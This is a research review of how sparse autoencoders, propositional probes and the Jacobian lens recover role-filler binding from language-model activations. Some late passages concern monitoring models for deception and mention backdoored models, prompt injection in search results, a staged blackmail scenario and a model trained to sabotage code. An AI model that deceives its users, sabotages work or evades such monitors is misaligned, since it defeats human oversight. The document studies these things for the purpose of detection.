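To compare binding schemes, researchers have to choose the roles and fillers in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs only activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few of them:

a_i = max(0, e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ_i a_i d_i

The direction e_i detects feature i, c_i sets its threshold, and a_i is its strength. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions d_i of the active features (those with strength above zero). Training keeps x̂ close to x while limiting how many features are active or their total strength. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so an activation is described by a short list of labels such as "green, square".

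If every label names a single concept, the green square with the blue circle and the blue square with the green circle both give the list "green, blue, square, circle". The same would happen with any tool that turns an activation into a list of words. If the model adds its concept vectors, the activations for the two pairs are identical and no dictionary can separate them. If the model uses a tensor product, the activations differ, but the dictionary loses the difference.

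Let green and square both be (1, 0), and blue and circle both be (0, 1). The tensor product has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the first scene, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) for the exchanged scene. A feature for green, whatever the shape, adds the same amount to both entries of the first row, and a feature for square, whatever the colour, does the same for the first column. The four features' best approximation to either scene is a grid with ½ everywhere. The error is a grid with rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½) for the first scene, and the same grid with the signs reversed for the second. The pairing is therefore entirely in the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct.

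### Lists for separate tokens

An SAE gives a separate list for every token, which often solves the problem. If an attention head has copied "green" onto "square" and "blue" onto "circle", the lists are "green, square" at one token and "blue, circle" at the other.

If the model uses tags, the lists must include features for them. "Alice" and "France" would both have a feature marking the first pair. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas doubt that an SAE would find such features. Feng and Steinhardt's tags only need to be far apart, so they could be practically random from one text to the next, which would leave the SAE no regular pattern to learn.

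This is less likely given a later finding by Dai and colleagues that models encode the order of items along a consistent direction. An SAE could learn a feature for "second item in a list", but a researcher might still overlook it because the texts that activate it would have no topic in common.

At a full stop, a single list of active features has to describe the whole sentence. "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain" contain the same words, so the dictionary has to represent who helped whom.

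### One feature per pair, or separate parts

A dictionary could have a feature for every pair, such as "captain as subject", or separate features for the words and the roles. Separate features work when each token holds one item, but they fail at a full stop, because "captain", "baker", "subject" and "object" would all be active whether the captain or the baker was the subject.

Pair features work there, but the dictionary needs many more of them. The first row of the table uses the 80 nouns from McCoy and colleagues' short sentences, and the other rows use illustrative round numbers. The 400 roles combine 20 possible positions for the word with 20 for the token that stores it, as in the scheme that fitted GPT-OSS-20b best.

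| What the dictionary covers | Separate features | Pair features |
|---|---|---|
| 80 nouns in 2 roles | 82 | 160 |
| 50,000 words in 20 roles | 50,020 | 1 million |
| 50,000 words in 400 roles | 50,400 | 20 million |
| 10,000 adjectives with 40,000 nouns | 50,000 | 400 million |

*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) discusses SAEs with 4,096 to 34 million features. Zhang and McCoy call the number of word-position pairs in natural language "hopelessly large", but a large SAE could cover a few dozen simple roles. Covering pairs of words would be much harder.

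An SAE also needs enough examples of each pair to learn it. If an adjective and a noun each appear independently in one sentence in 10,000, they appear together in one sentence in 100 million. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty for SAEs, uses up to 1 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per sentence, that is 50 million sentences, so the pair would appear less than once on average.

There may also be no single SAE feature that reliably detects a green square, as happens when a model gives its objects arbitrary roles. An SAE detects each feature with a weighted sum and a threshold, so it has the same limits as a linear probe. Huang and colleagues argue that linear probes are insufficient for testing binding, because separating the combinations linearly could take exponentially many dimensions. The dictionary could have features for "green in the first object" and "square in the first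 object", but the reader would have to notice that both describe the same object.

### How the sparsity penalty favours pairs

An SAE can learn pair features even if the model represents the concepts separately. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the usual training loss as

|x − x̂|² + λ · sparsity(a)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a red triangle that the model represents as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of length 1. With separate features, the SAE needs two active features with a total strength of 2. With a single feature along their sum, it needs one with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the pair feature has the lower penalty, whether the penalty counts active features or adds up their strengths.

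Pair features require a larger dictionary. Two shapes and three colours need six pair features rather than five separate ones, and a large SAE easily has room for the extra one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) points out that the incentive to use pair features exists even when the model treats the concepts as independent.

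A feature labelled "green square" is therefore weak evidence that the model has bound anything. Suppose the model only adds perpendicular concept vectors of length 1, and the SAE has learned the direction (g + s)/√2 for "green square" and similar directions for the other pairs. With one object in the text, the feature looks perfect. With a green square and a blue circle in one vector, the scores are

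green square: (g + s) · (g + s + b + c) / √2 = √2

blue square: (b + s) · (g + s + b + c) / √2 = √2

The scores for "blue circle" and "green circle" are also √2. If the thresholds are equal, either all four features are active or none are. Testing the feature on texts with two objects would show this.

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) built artificial data to test whether the sparsity penalty produces combined features. They later accepted an objection that the combinations were the true features in their first dataset. Even researchers who create the data themselves can find it hard to say what an SAE should have found.

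### How pair features hide their shared parts

Several studies have looked for shared parts among the features of a trained SAE. According to Bussmann and colleagues, earlier work found that when a dictionary's size was doubled, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) trained one SAE on the features of another and found that many of those features were combinations of more basic ones.

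This approach suits features that are sums of concept vectors, such as (g + s)/√2. It can miss features that are products. The dot product of two role-filler pairs is

(f ⊗ r) · (f′ ⊗ r′) = (f · f′)(r · r′)

If the vectors for subject and object are perpendicular, the dot product of "captain as subject" and "captain as object" is zero, so the two features look no more related than any other pair, even though they share a word.

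A common measure of combined features can also miss features that each join a role to a filler. *C²R* averages each feature's highest cosine similarity to any other feature. Its training penalty lowers this average consistently across five training runs on Gemma-2-2B, and also lowers it in a model with about 8 billion parameters. The lower average suggests less overlap between features, but a dictionary of role-filler pairs would also have a low average if the pairs were perpendicular to each other.

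The 192 directions for squares and colours in OthelloGPT raise the same difficulty, so Lee and colleagues needed a different kind of probe to look for shared vectors.

### Duplicate and missing features

Wattenberg and Viégas describe how binding could lead an SAE to find several features for one concept. Suppose an attention head adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one:

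t′_i = t_i + A t_(i−1)

If the model has a direction v for toxic content, a toxic word now adds v at its own token and Av at the next. An SAE would learn both directions, and its dictionary could double in size without covering any new concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features.

Echo features could also mislead researchers who use them to change a model's behaviour, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour may not be the best one for controlling it. For example, a probe trained on the last token of a prompt might detect toxicity along Av alone. Subtracting Av would then remove the information that the previous word was toxic but leave v, which might have more influence on the next word.

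With an outer product, m concepts can produce m² pair features. Features for common pairs would look like needlessly specific versions of one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas cite an earlier SAE that had one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry. Features for rare pairs might never appear in the dictionary. In their example, "inspiring architecture", an SAE might find each word but not the combination. They present these ideas as conjecture based on idealised cases.

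Bogdan and Lindsey's two slots are the closest thing to echo features found since. Qwen3-32B doesn't use the prior-entity slot for some questions, so a feature for "the previous character is tall" might predict a trait without controlling every answer that depends on it. But Bogdan and Lindsey trained a supervised probe, so their result doesn't show that an SAE would find features for both slots.

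Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for one linear map that turns many features into their duplicates. With 15 traits and vectors of several thousand numbers, such a map would almost certainly exist even if the two sets were unrelated, so researchers would need to fit the map on some traits and test it on others.

### Features computed from a fitted tensor product

Zhang and McCoy tested whether the features of an SAE could come from a tensor product. They used the same sentences as for their derived probes and looked for 159 features, one for each pair of a role and a word (77 + 77 + 5).

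They compared three dictionaries for each model:

- A top-k SAE learned its features without labels and kept only the k strongest for each sentence. The chosen versions had 1,024 to 4,096 features, with k between 8 and 128.
- A supervised SAE had one feature for each of the 159 pairs and an extra training loss that rewarded the correct ones.
- The third dictionary needed no SAE training. The researchers computed its 159 features from the tensor product they had already fitted.

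The strength of the computed feature for "actor as subject" is the derived subject probe's score for "actor", with negative values set to zero. An approximate inverse of the detectors then turns the strengths back into an activation.

The table gives the share of variance that each dictionary reconstructs (R²) and the quality of its features. Quality is the probability that a feature is stronger in a random sentence that contains its pair than in one that doesn't, so an uninformative feature would score 50%. Zhang and McCoy assigned each top-k feature to the pair it matched best in the training sentences.

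| Model | Top-k: R² | Top-k: quality | Supervised: R² | Supervised: quality | Computed: R² | Computed: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 | 72.5% | 0.97 | 100.0% | 0.93 | 99.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 | 92.6% | 0.99 | 97.3% | 0.97 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 | 80.8% | 0.96 | 99.4% | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 94.1% | 1.00 | 99.8% | 0.99 | 94.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.98 | 94.0% | 0.99 | 99.9% | 0.98 | 99.3% |
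| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 | 97.9% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 0.98 | 99.9% |

The computed features do nearly as well as the supervised ones in most models, and have higher quality than the top-k features in all six. But the quality score is a weak test of binding. A feature that is equally active whenever "actor" appears, as subject or object, would score 99.4% without distinguishing the roles. Among sentences without "actor" as subject, only one in 77 has it as object, and each of those counts as a tie, so the score is 1 − ½ × 1/77. Comparing "actor as subject" only with "actor as object" would be a much better test.

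A high reconstruction R² doesn't mean that three pairs describe the activation well. For the three language models, the fitted tensor product explains only 64% to 74% of the variance, but the features computed from it reconstruct 98% or more. Unless the two calculations weight the vector's components differently, the features' strengths must carry information beyond which three pairs are present.

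The target features were role-word pairs, so the experiment shows that researchers can compute useful pair features from shared word and role vectors, but not that an ordinary SAE recovers those vectors.

Zhang and McCoy fitted tensor products to the three embedding models using sentences in which seven nouns never appeared as subject and seven others never appeared as object. The average R² was 0.95 on sentences with at least one of these withheld noun-role pairs and 0.97 on other new sentences. The tensor product could build the withheld pairs from their parts, but an SAE trained on the same sentences with one feature per pair would have no feature for them.

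### Tests on new combinations and adjectives

Few studies have directly tested SAEs on several entities that exchange attributes. The closest evidence comes from studies of new combinations and of single objects.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela and Joshi (2026) found that SAEs failed on new combinations of familiar concepts. To find out why, they kept the learned dictionary but replaced the SAE's quick detection step with a slower search for the best sparse description of each activation. This did not eliminate the failures, and many of the dictionary's directions were substantially wrong. Features that merge two concepts could cause such failures, but so could other errors in the directions.

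In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested how a preceding adjective changes a noun's features. If features simply added together, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs behaved this way on artificial data. In language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, however, adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that had been active at the noun, and the share rose with the number of adjectives.

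Feature absorption, in which a feature for "yellow shovel" replaces a general one for "shovel", would produce this pattern. It probably isn't the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption lost features in much the same way. In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the information may have been present before the noun's activation changed. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the adjective's meaning from the effect of adding any word. Inserting a word that doesn't describe the shovel would be a useful comparison.

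*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) reports results more favourable to feature lists. In many of the 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour it covers, adding up the effects of individual features explained most of the measured variation in behaviour. This is compatible with binding, because the effects of "captain as subject" and "baker as object" can also add up.

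A direct test could compare a model's activations at the full stops after "The captain helped the baker" and "The baker helped the captain". Researchers would first check whether any SAE features distinguish the two activations. They would then ask the model who helped whom, letting it attend to the sentence only through the full stop, once with the original activation and once with the SAE's reconstruction. If the model could answer correctly only with the original, the SAE would have lost the information about who helped whom.

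### Dictionaries with more structure

Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages its features to be general, and the larger ones add detail. This reduces the number of combined features, but the SAE still describes the activation as a sum of features. It could restore a general feature for "captain" without recording whether the captain is the subject.

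*Tree SAE* (2026) organises features in a hierarchy, so that a feature for commas can sit below one for punctuation. A role-filler pair fits less easily into a tree because each branch has only one parent, and "captain as subject" belongs with both the other "captain" features and the other subject features. A grid of words and roles would represent both relationships.

*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) proposes a dictionary based on products of linear readings. Such products could help with binding, since Huang and colleagues' quadratic probes recovered far more binding information from an image model's summary token than linear probes did. But the bilinear autoencoder paper is about curved sets of activations, not entities and their attributes.

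### Comparing tokens to recover the pairing

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a list for one token was never meant to describe relations between tokens. Attention computes many of these relations, and researchers can express an attention score in terms of features. If the query token has features with strengths a_i and directions d_i, and the key token has features with strengths a′_j and directions d′_j, the score is approximately

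Σ_i Σ_j a_i a′_j (W_Q d_i) · (W_K d′_j)

This sum leaves out the constant terms, the SAE's error and the effect of position. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. If the tokens match because both belong to the first entity-attribute pair, the term for their two tag features should be large. The tags have to be in the dictionary, though, because the sum would miss any tag left in the SAE's error.

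Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training an SAE on the differences between tokens. For an entity and an attribute with the same binding ID k, the difference is

f_A(a) − f_E(e) + b_A(k) − b_E(k)

If b_A(k) − b_E(k) is the same for every k, it marks the two tokens as a pair, and the SAE could learn a single feature for it. If the difference changes with k, the SAE would need a separate feature for each binding ID. Wattenberg and Viégas base the idea on earlier studies of the 2018 language model BERT, which found that distances between transformed token vectors reflected how far apart the words were in the sentence's grammatical tree. They did not test the idea on binding.

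Both methods need the two items to be at different tokens. When the vector at a full stop encodes the whole sentence, comparing it with the vectors at other tokens may show where its information came from. But an SAE still needs pair features, or a way to unbind the roles, to describe who helped whom from that vector alone.

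## Reading who did what from a model's activations

People who monitor a model through its activations usually want to recover statements, such as "the doctor treated the nurse". The concepts doctor, treat and nurse fit "the nurse treated the doctor" equally well. The difference can be crucial for safety, because a model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model. To recover a statement, a tool has to identify the participants, the relation between them, and whether each participant is the agent, who acts, or the patient, whom the action affects.

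Comparing whole activations is too crude a way to read who did what. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive sentence that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and an active one with the roles exchanged ("The author saved the lawyer"). In four models with up to 8 billion parameters, the similarity between activations reflected the sentences' grammar but not whether the roles matched, whereas people's similarity ratings did reflect the roles.

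A code that contains the roles could still give this result. The model might, for example, store words at the full stop by their linear position, the scheme that fitted best in McCoy and colleagues' experiments. Both comparison sentences swap the positions of the two nouns, but the active one also keeps the original's sentence pattern, so its representation would be closer to the original's. Denning and colleagues also found little role information in smaller sets of hidden units, but some attention heads captured the roles regardless of grammar.

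### Assembling a proposition from its parts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built a tool that outputs statements. It works in three steps:

1. Domain probes find the items. There is one classifier for each type of item, such as names or occupations, and it reports which item of that type a token represents, if any.
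2. A similarity score compares the items within a binding subspace, the directions that hold the tags Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier.
3. A matching step pairs each name with the most similar item of another type. The type supplies the relation, so an occupation gives WorksAs and a country gives LivesIn.

Take the text "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." The domain probes find two names and two occupations. Suppose the binding subspace has two dimensions, with the invented coordinates shown in brackets. The dot products are then:

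| | nurse (0.9, 0.2) | physicist (0.1, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Greg (1.0, 0.1) | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Laura (0.2, 0.9) | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The highest score in each row gives WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist).

The hard part is finding the subspace, which Feng and colleagues do with second derivatives. Let F(x, y) measure how strongly the model treats a name and an attribute as a pair after a researcher adds x to the name's activation and y to the attribute's. For small changes,

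F(x, y) ≈ (terms in x alone) + (terms in y alone) + xᵀ H y

The terms in x alone include changes that favour a name regardless of the attribute. H, the matrix of mixed second derivatives ∂²F / ∂x_i ∂y_j, captures the part that depends on both changes together, as matching two tags must. The directions in which H is largest make up the binding subspace. Because the derivatives measure effects on the model's behaviour, this subspace is less likely than an ordinary probe's directions to hold information the model ignores.

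Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple English templates, but the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. A probe that had learned only the positions of words in the templates would probably have failed on both.

The probes also stayed accurate in three settings where the model's answers did not match the text: one with an instruction injected into the prompt, one with a backdoor (hidden training to misbehave when a trigger appears), and one involving gender bias. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent the text faithfully but answer unfaithfully. The probes show that the right pairing was available in the activations. But a program that parsed the text would also have stayed accurate, so this doesn't establish that the model relied on the right pairing at any point while producing the wrong answer.

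The method as described would not recover who treated whom in "the doctor treated the nurse". In WorksAs(Greg, nurse), the types of the two items determine each one's position. But a doctor and a nurse are both people, so a shared tag would show only that they belong to the same event. A similar problem arises when an entity has two attributes of the same type. If a boot comes from Mexico and goes to Turkey, both countries match the boot. The separate directions that Dai and colleagues found for entities and relations might distinguish the two countries.

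Probes may also miss changes in the facts. Work by Tang and colleagues suggests that models leave the original tags unchanged and gather later changes only when a question arrives. If so, a probe that reads the original mentions would probably keep returning the old facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the broader objection that the method is far from open-ended. Researchers must choose the types of item and train a classifier for each, so the probes cannot produce a proposition that nobody anticipated.

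### A lens that returns a list of words

A more open-ended tool appeared in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" now or later. To compute it, the researchers take derivatives of the final layer's activations h_final with respect to those at layer ℓ, and average them over token positions and a thousand prompts:

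J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The matrix W_U turns final activations into token scores, and sorting the scores gives a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that can be built from a few lens directions, usually at most 25. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

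The J-space is small, but it strongly affects some answers. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider", which isn't in the prompt. Exchanging the strengths of the spider and ant directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such exchanges worked 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers therefore describe the J-space as a workspace, a shared store that many of the model's computations can use.

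But the lens outputs a list of tokens, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" learns that these concepts are present but not how they relate to each other. The lens has no direction for "doctor as agent" because no single token has that meaning.

The averaging may also remove information about roles. A mark for "agent" at the token "doctor" makes the answer "doctor" more likely when the question is who treated someone, and less likely when the question is who received treatment. Over many contexts these effects would tend to cancel, leaving only the general tendency to say "doctor".

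Models may also be able to do simple binding without the workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when researchers deleted the most active contents of the J-space, Claude could still pull facts out of passages about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space contains roles. They wrote 600 groups of four sentences. The sentences in each group vary whether a given person is the agent or the patient and whether that person comes first or second, so a probe can't infer the role from word order alone. The groups used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four grammatical constructions.

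They trained linear probes to predict the person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would score 0.50.

| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Residual stream without the J-space part | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| J-space part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

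The random subspace is an essential control because the J-space part uses only 16 directions in Qwen's 5,120-dimensional residual stream, and almost any subspace that small would lose most of the information. In the Gemma models, the J-space scores only 0.016 lower than the random subspace. This is good evidence that the J-space holds no more role information than a random subspace, but much weaker evidence that it holds less. Quadratic probes did not raise the J-space's score above the random subspace's either.

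Dawlah and colleagues ask "Who treated someone?" after the sentence, so their null result covers only a model that reads the sentence without any sign that roles will matter. Gurnee and colleagues found that the task affects what enters the J-space. When a model continued a passage with fixed line widths, it wrapped the lines correctly, but the lens showed almost no character counts. The counts did appear when a question required them. Roles might also enter the J-space if the question came first. Dawlah and colleagues could not have detected this because they probed at the end of the sentence, before the question.

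### Why the probes did not transfer

The high scores come from probes tested on the same pair of people they were trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues trained on two pairs and tested on the third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below chance, to 0.283 for the whole residual stream and 0.320 for the J-space. They attribute this to the probing setup because every source of activations failed in the same way.

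Even a perfectly systematic code would not transfer to new pairs in this test, because the label records whether one chosen person is the agent. A probe can learn which person that is for doctor and nurse, but nothing in a sentence about a driver and a passenger marks which of them was chosen. The failure therefore doesn't show that the model stores each pair's roles separately, and the high scores don't show that it has a general code for "agent".

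This problem disappears at the person's own token, because the label refers to whoever is named there. The whole residual stream transferred with an accuracy of 0.594 to 0.644, and the J-space with 0.510 to 0.524. The first range looks low partly because no probe could score above 0.75 in a group of four like this one. "The doctor treated the lawyer" and "The doctor was treated by the lawyer" are identical up to the word "doctor", so a left-to-right model has the same activation there in both. When the doctor comes second, the word "by" just before reveals the role, so the transfer may reflect that cue rather than a general representation of agents.

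### Pushing the role and deleting the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. They estimated a direction from the average gradient of the model's preference for answering with one person over the other, then added or subtracted it at that person's token. In both Gemma models, this changed the answers as intended. That alone doesn't show a change of role, because the direction might just make the word "doctor" a more likely answer.

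They therefore measured the gap between sentences in which the doctor is the agent and sentences in which the doctor is the patient. The first row of the table averages one of their groups, with log-odds above zero favouring "doctor" as the answer to who treated someone. The other two rows are invented to show the logic:

| | Doctor is agent | Doctor is patient | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 8.56 | −1.69 | 10.25 |
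| Push that favours the word "doctor" | 9.56 | −0.69 | 10.25 |
| Push that turns the doctor into the agent | 8.56 | 1.31 | 7.25 |

The binding score is the average amount by which the gap shrinks when researchers push towards agent and towards patient. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest push moved the log-odds by 1.255 on average, but the score was −0.181, meaning the gap grew slightly. As a control, researchers pushed along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence, which gave a score of −0.216. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the control.

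This null result is hard to interpret. If the model stores the role along one direction and later layers read it linearly, a push along that direction would have the same effect on both kinds of sentence. The binding score would then be zero even though the push had changed what the model uses. The gap between the two kinds of sentence would shrink only if the effect levelled off once the doctor was clearly the agent. Feng and Steinhardt's tag exchange did not have this problem, because they shifted each item according to the tag it already had.

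A check on the editing method also failed. Exchanging the lens directions for two people, such as "doctor" and "nurse", should make the model more likely to answer with the other person. Dawlah and colleagues required a rise in probability of at least 0.05, but the largest was 0.0048. Gurnee and colleagues had made such exchanges work, but they edited every token across a range of layers, while Dawlah and colleagues edited one token in one layer, about three quarters of the way through the model. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may have been too weak to affect binding, and suggest inserting the activation from the sentence with the opposite roles as a better check.

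The last experiment deleted the ten most active lens directions at one token. To separate damage to binding from general damage, the researchers also asked which person matched a professional cue. The deficit is the share of the model's margin lost on the role question minus the share lost on this second question. These are the results at the person's token:

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit with random directions |
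|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

Dawlah and colleagues count only the result for Gemma-3-27B-IT as positive, and it held with three versions of the lens. Deleting directions at the end of the sentence had almost no effect in any model. Gemma-3-27B-IT is larger than Gemma-3-12B and is the only one of the three models they describe as instruction-tuned, so they can't tell whether size or instruction tuning matters. Testing the version of Gemma-3-27B without instruction tuning would help.

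The two Gemma models may differ less than this suggests. Gemma-3-12B has almost the same deficit, but the researchers discounted it because the model's accuracy on the second question fell too. That was reasonable, and the random deletion also did more damage in that model. But if part of its deficit is real, the effect requires neither instruction tuning nor 27 billion parameters.

The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT also doesn't show that the deleted directions encoded the role. When "The doctor" opens an active or passive sentence, the activation at "doctor" can't yet contain the role, so any damage there must come from losing something else, such as information about who the person is. Reporting the damage separately for people mentioned first and people mentioned second would show how much of it could involve the role.

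### What each readout allows a reader to say

When a propositional probe returns WorksAs(Greg, nurse), a reader can say that the model has paired Greg with "nurse" in directions that affect how it matches names with attributes, but not that the model will answer accordingly, as the three unfaithful settings show. The role probe on the residual stream supports the narrower claim that the activation at the end of this sentence distinguishes the doctor treating the nurse from the nurse treating the doctor. Using the role probe also requires knowing in advance which two people to ask about.

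The workspace lens needs no such list of candidates, but the reader has to work out how its words relate. In three of the examples that Gurnee and colleagues and Anthropic describe, the lens shows the word "fake". In one, the model was reading search results that contained a hidden attack, and in another, a staged scenario about blackmail. In the third, a model trained to sabotage code was starting its reply to an ordinary request. The lens gives the same word whether the fake thing is the search results, the scenario or perhaps the model's own work.

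*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, expects the lens to be useful but limited, for example as a source of hypotheses about unusual behaviour during audits. That is a sensible use for a list of words. Tools that describe an activation in full sentences can express relations, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that they take much more compute and may add details that the activation does not contain. A reader can check a claim about the doctor and the nurse against the text, but can't do this for a plan the model never writes down. If the lens shows "user" and "deceive" while the model is forming such a plan, the words alone don't show who would be deceiving whom.
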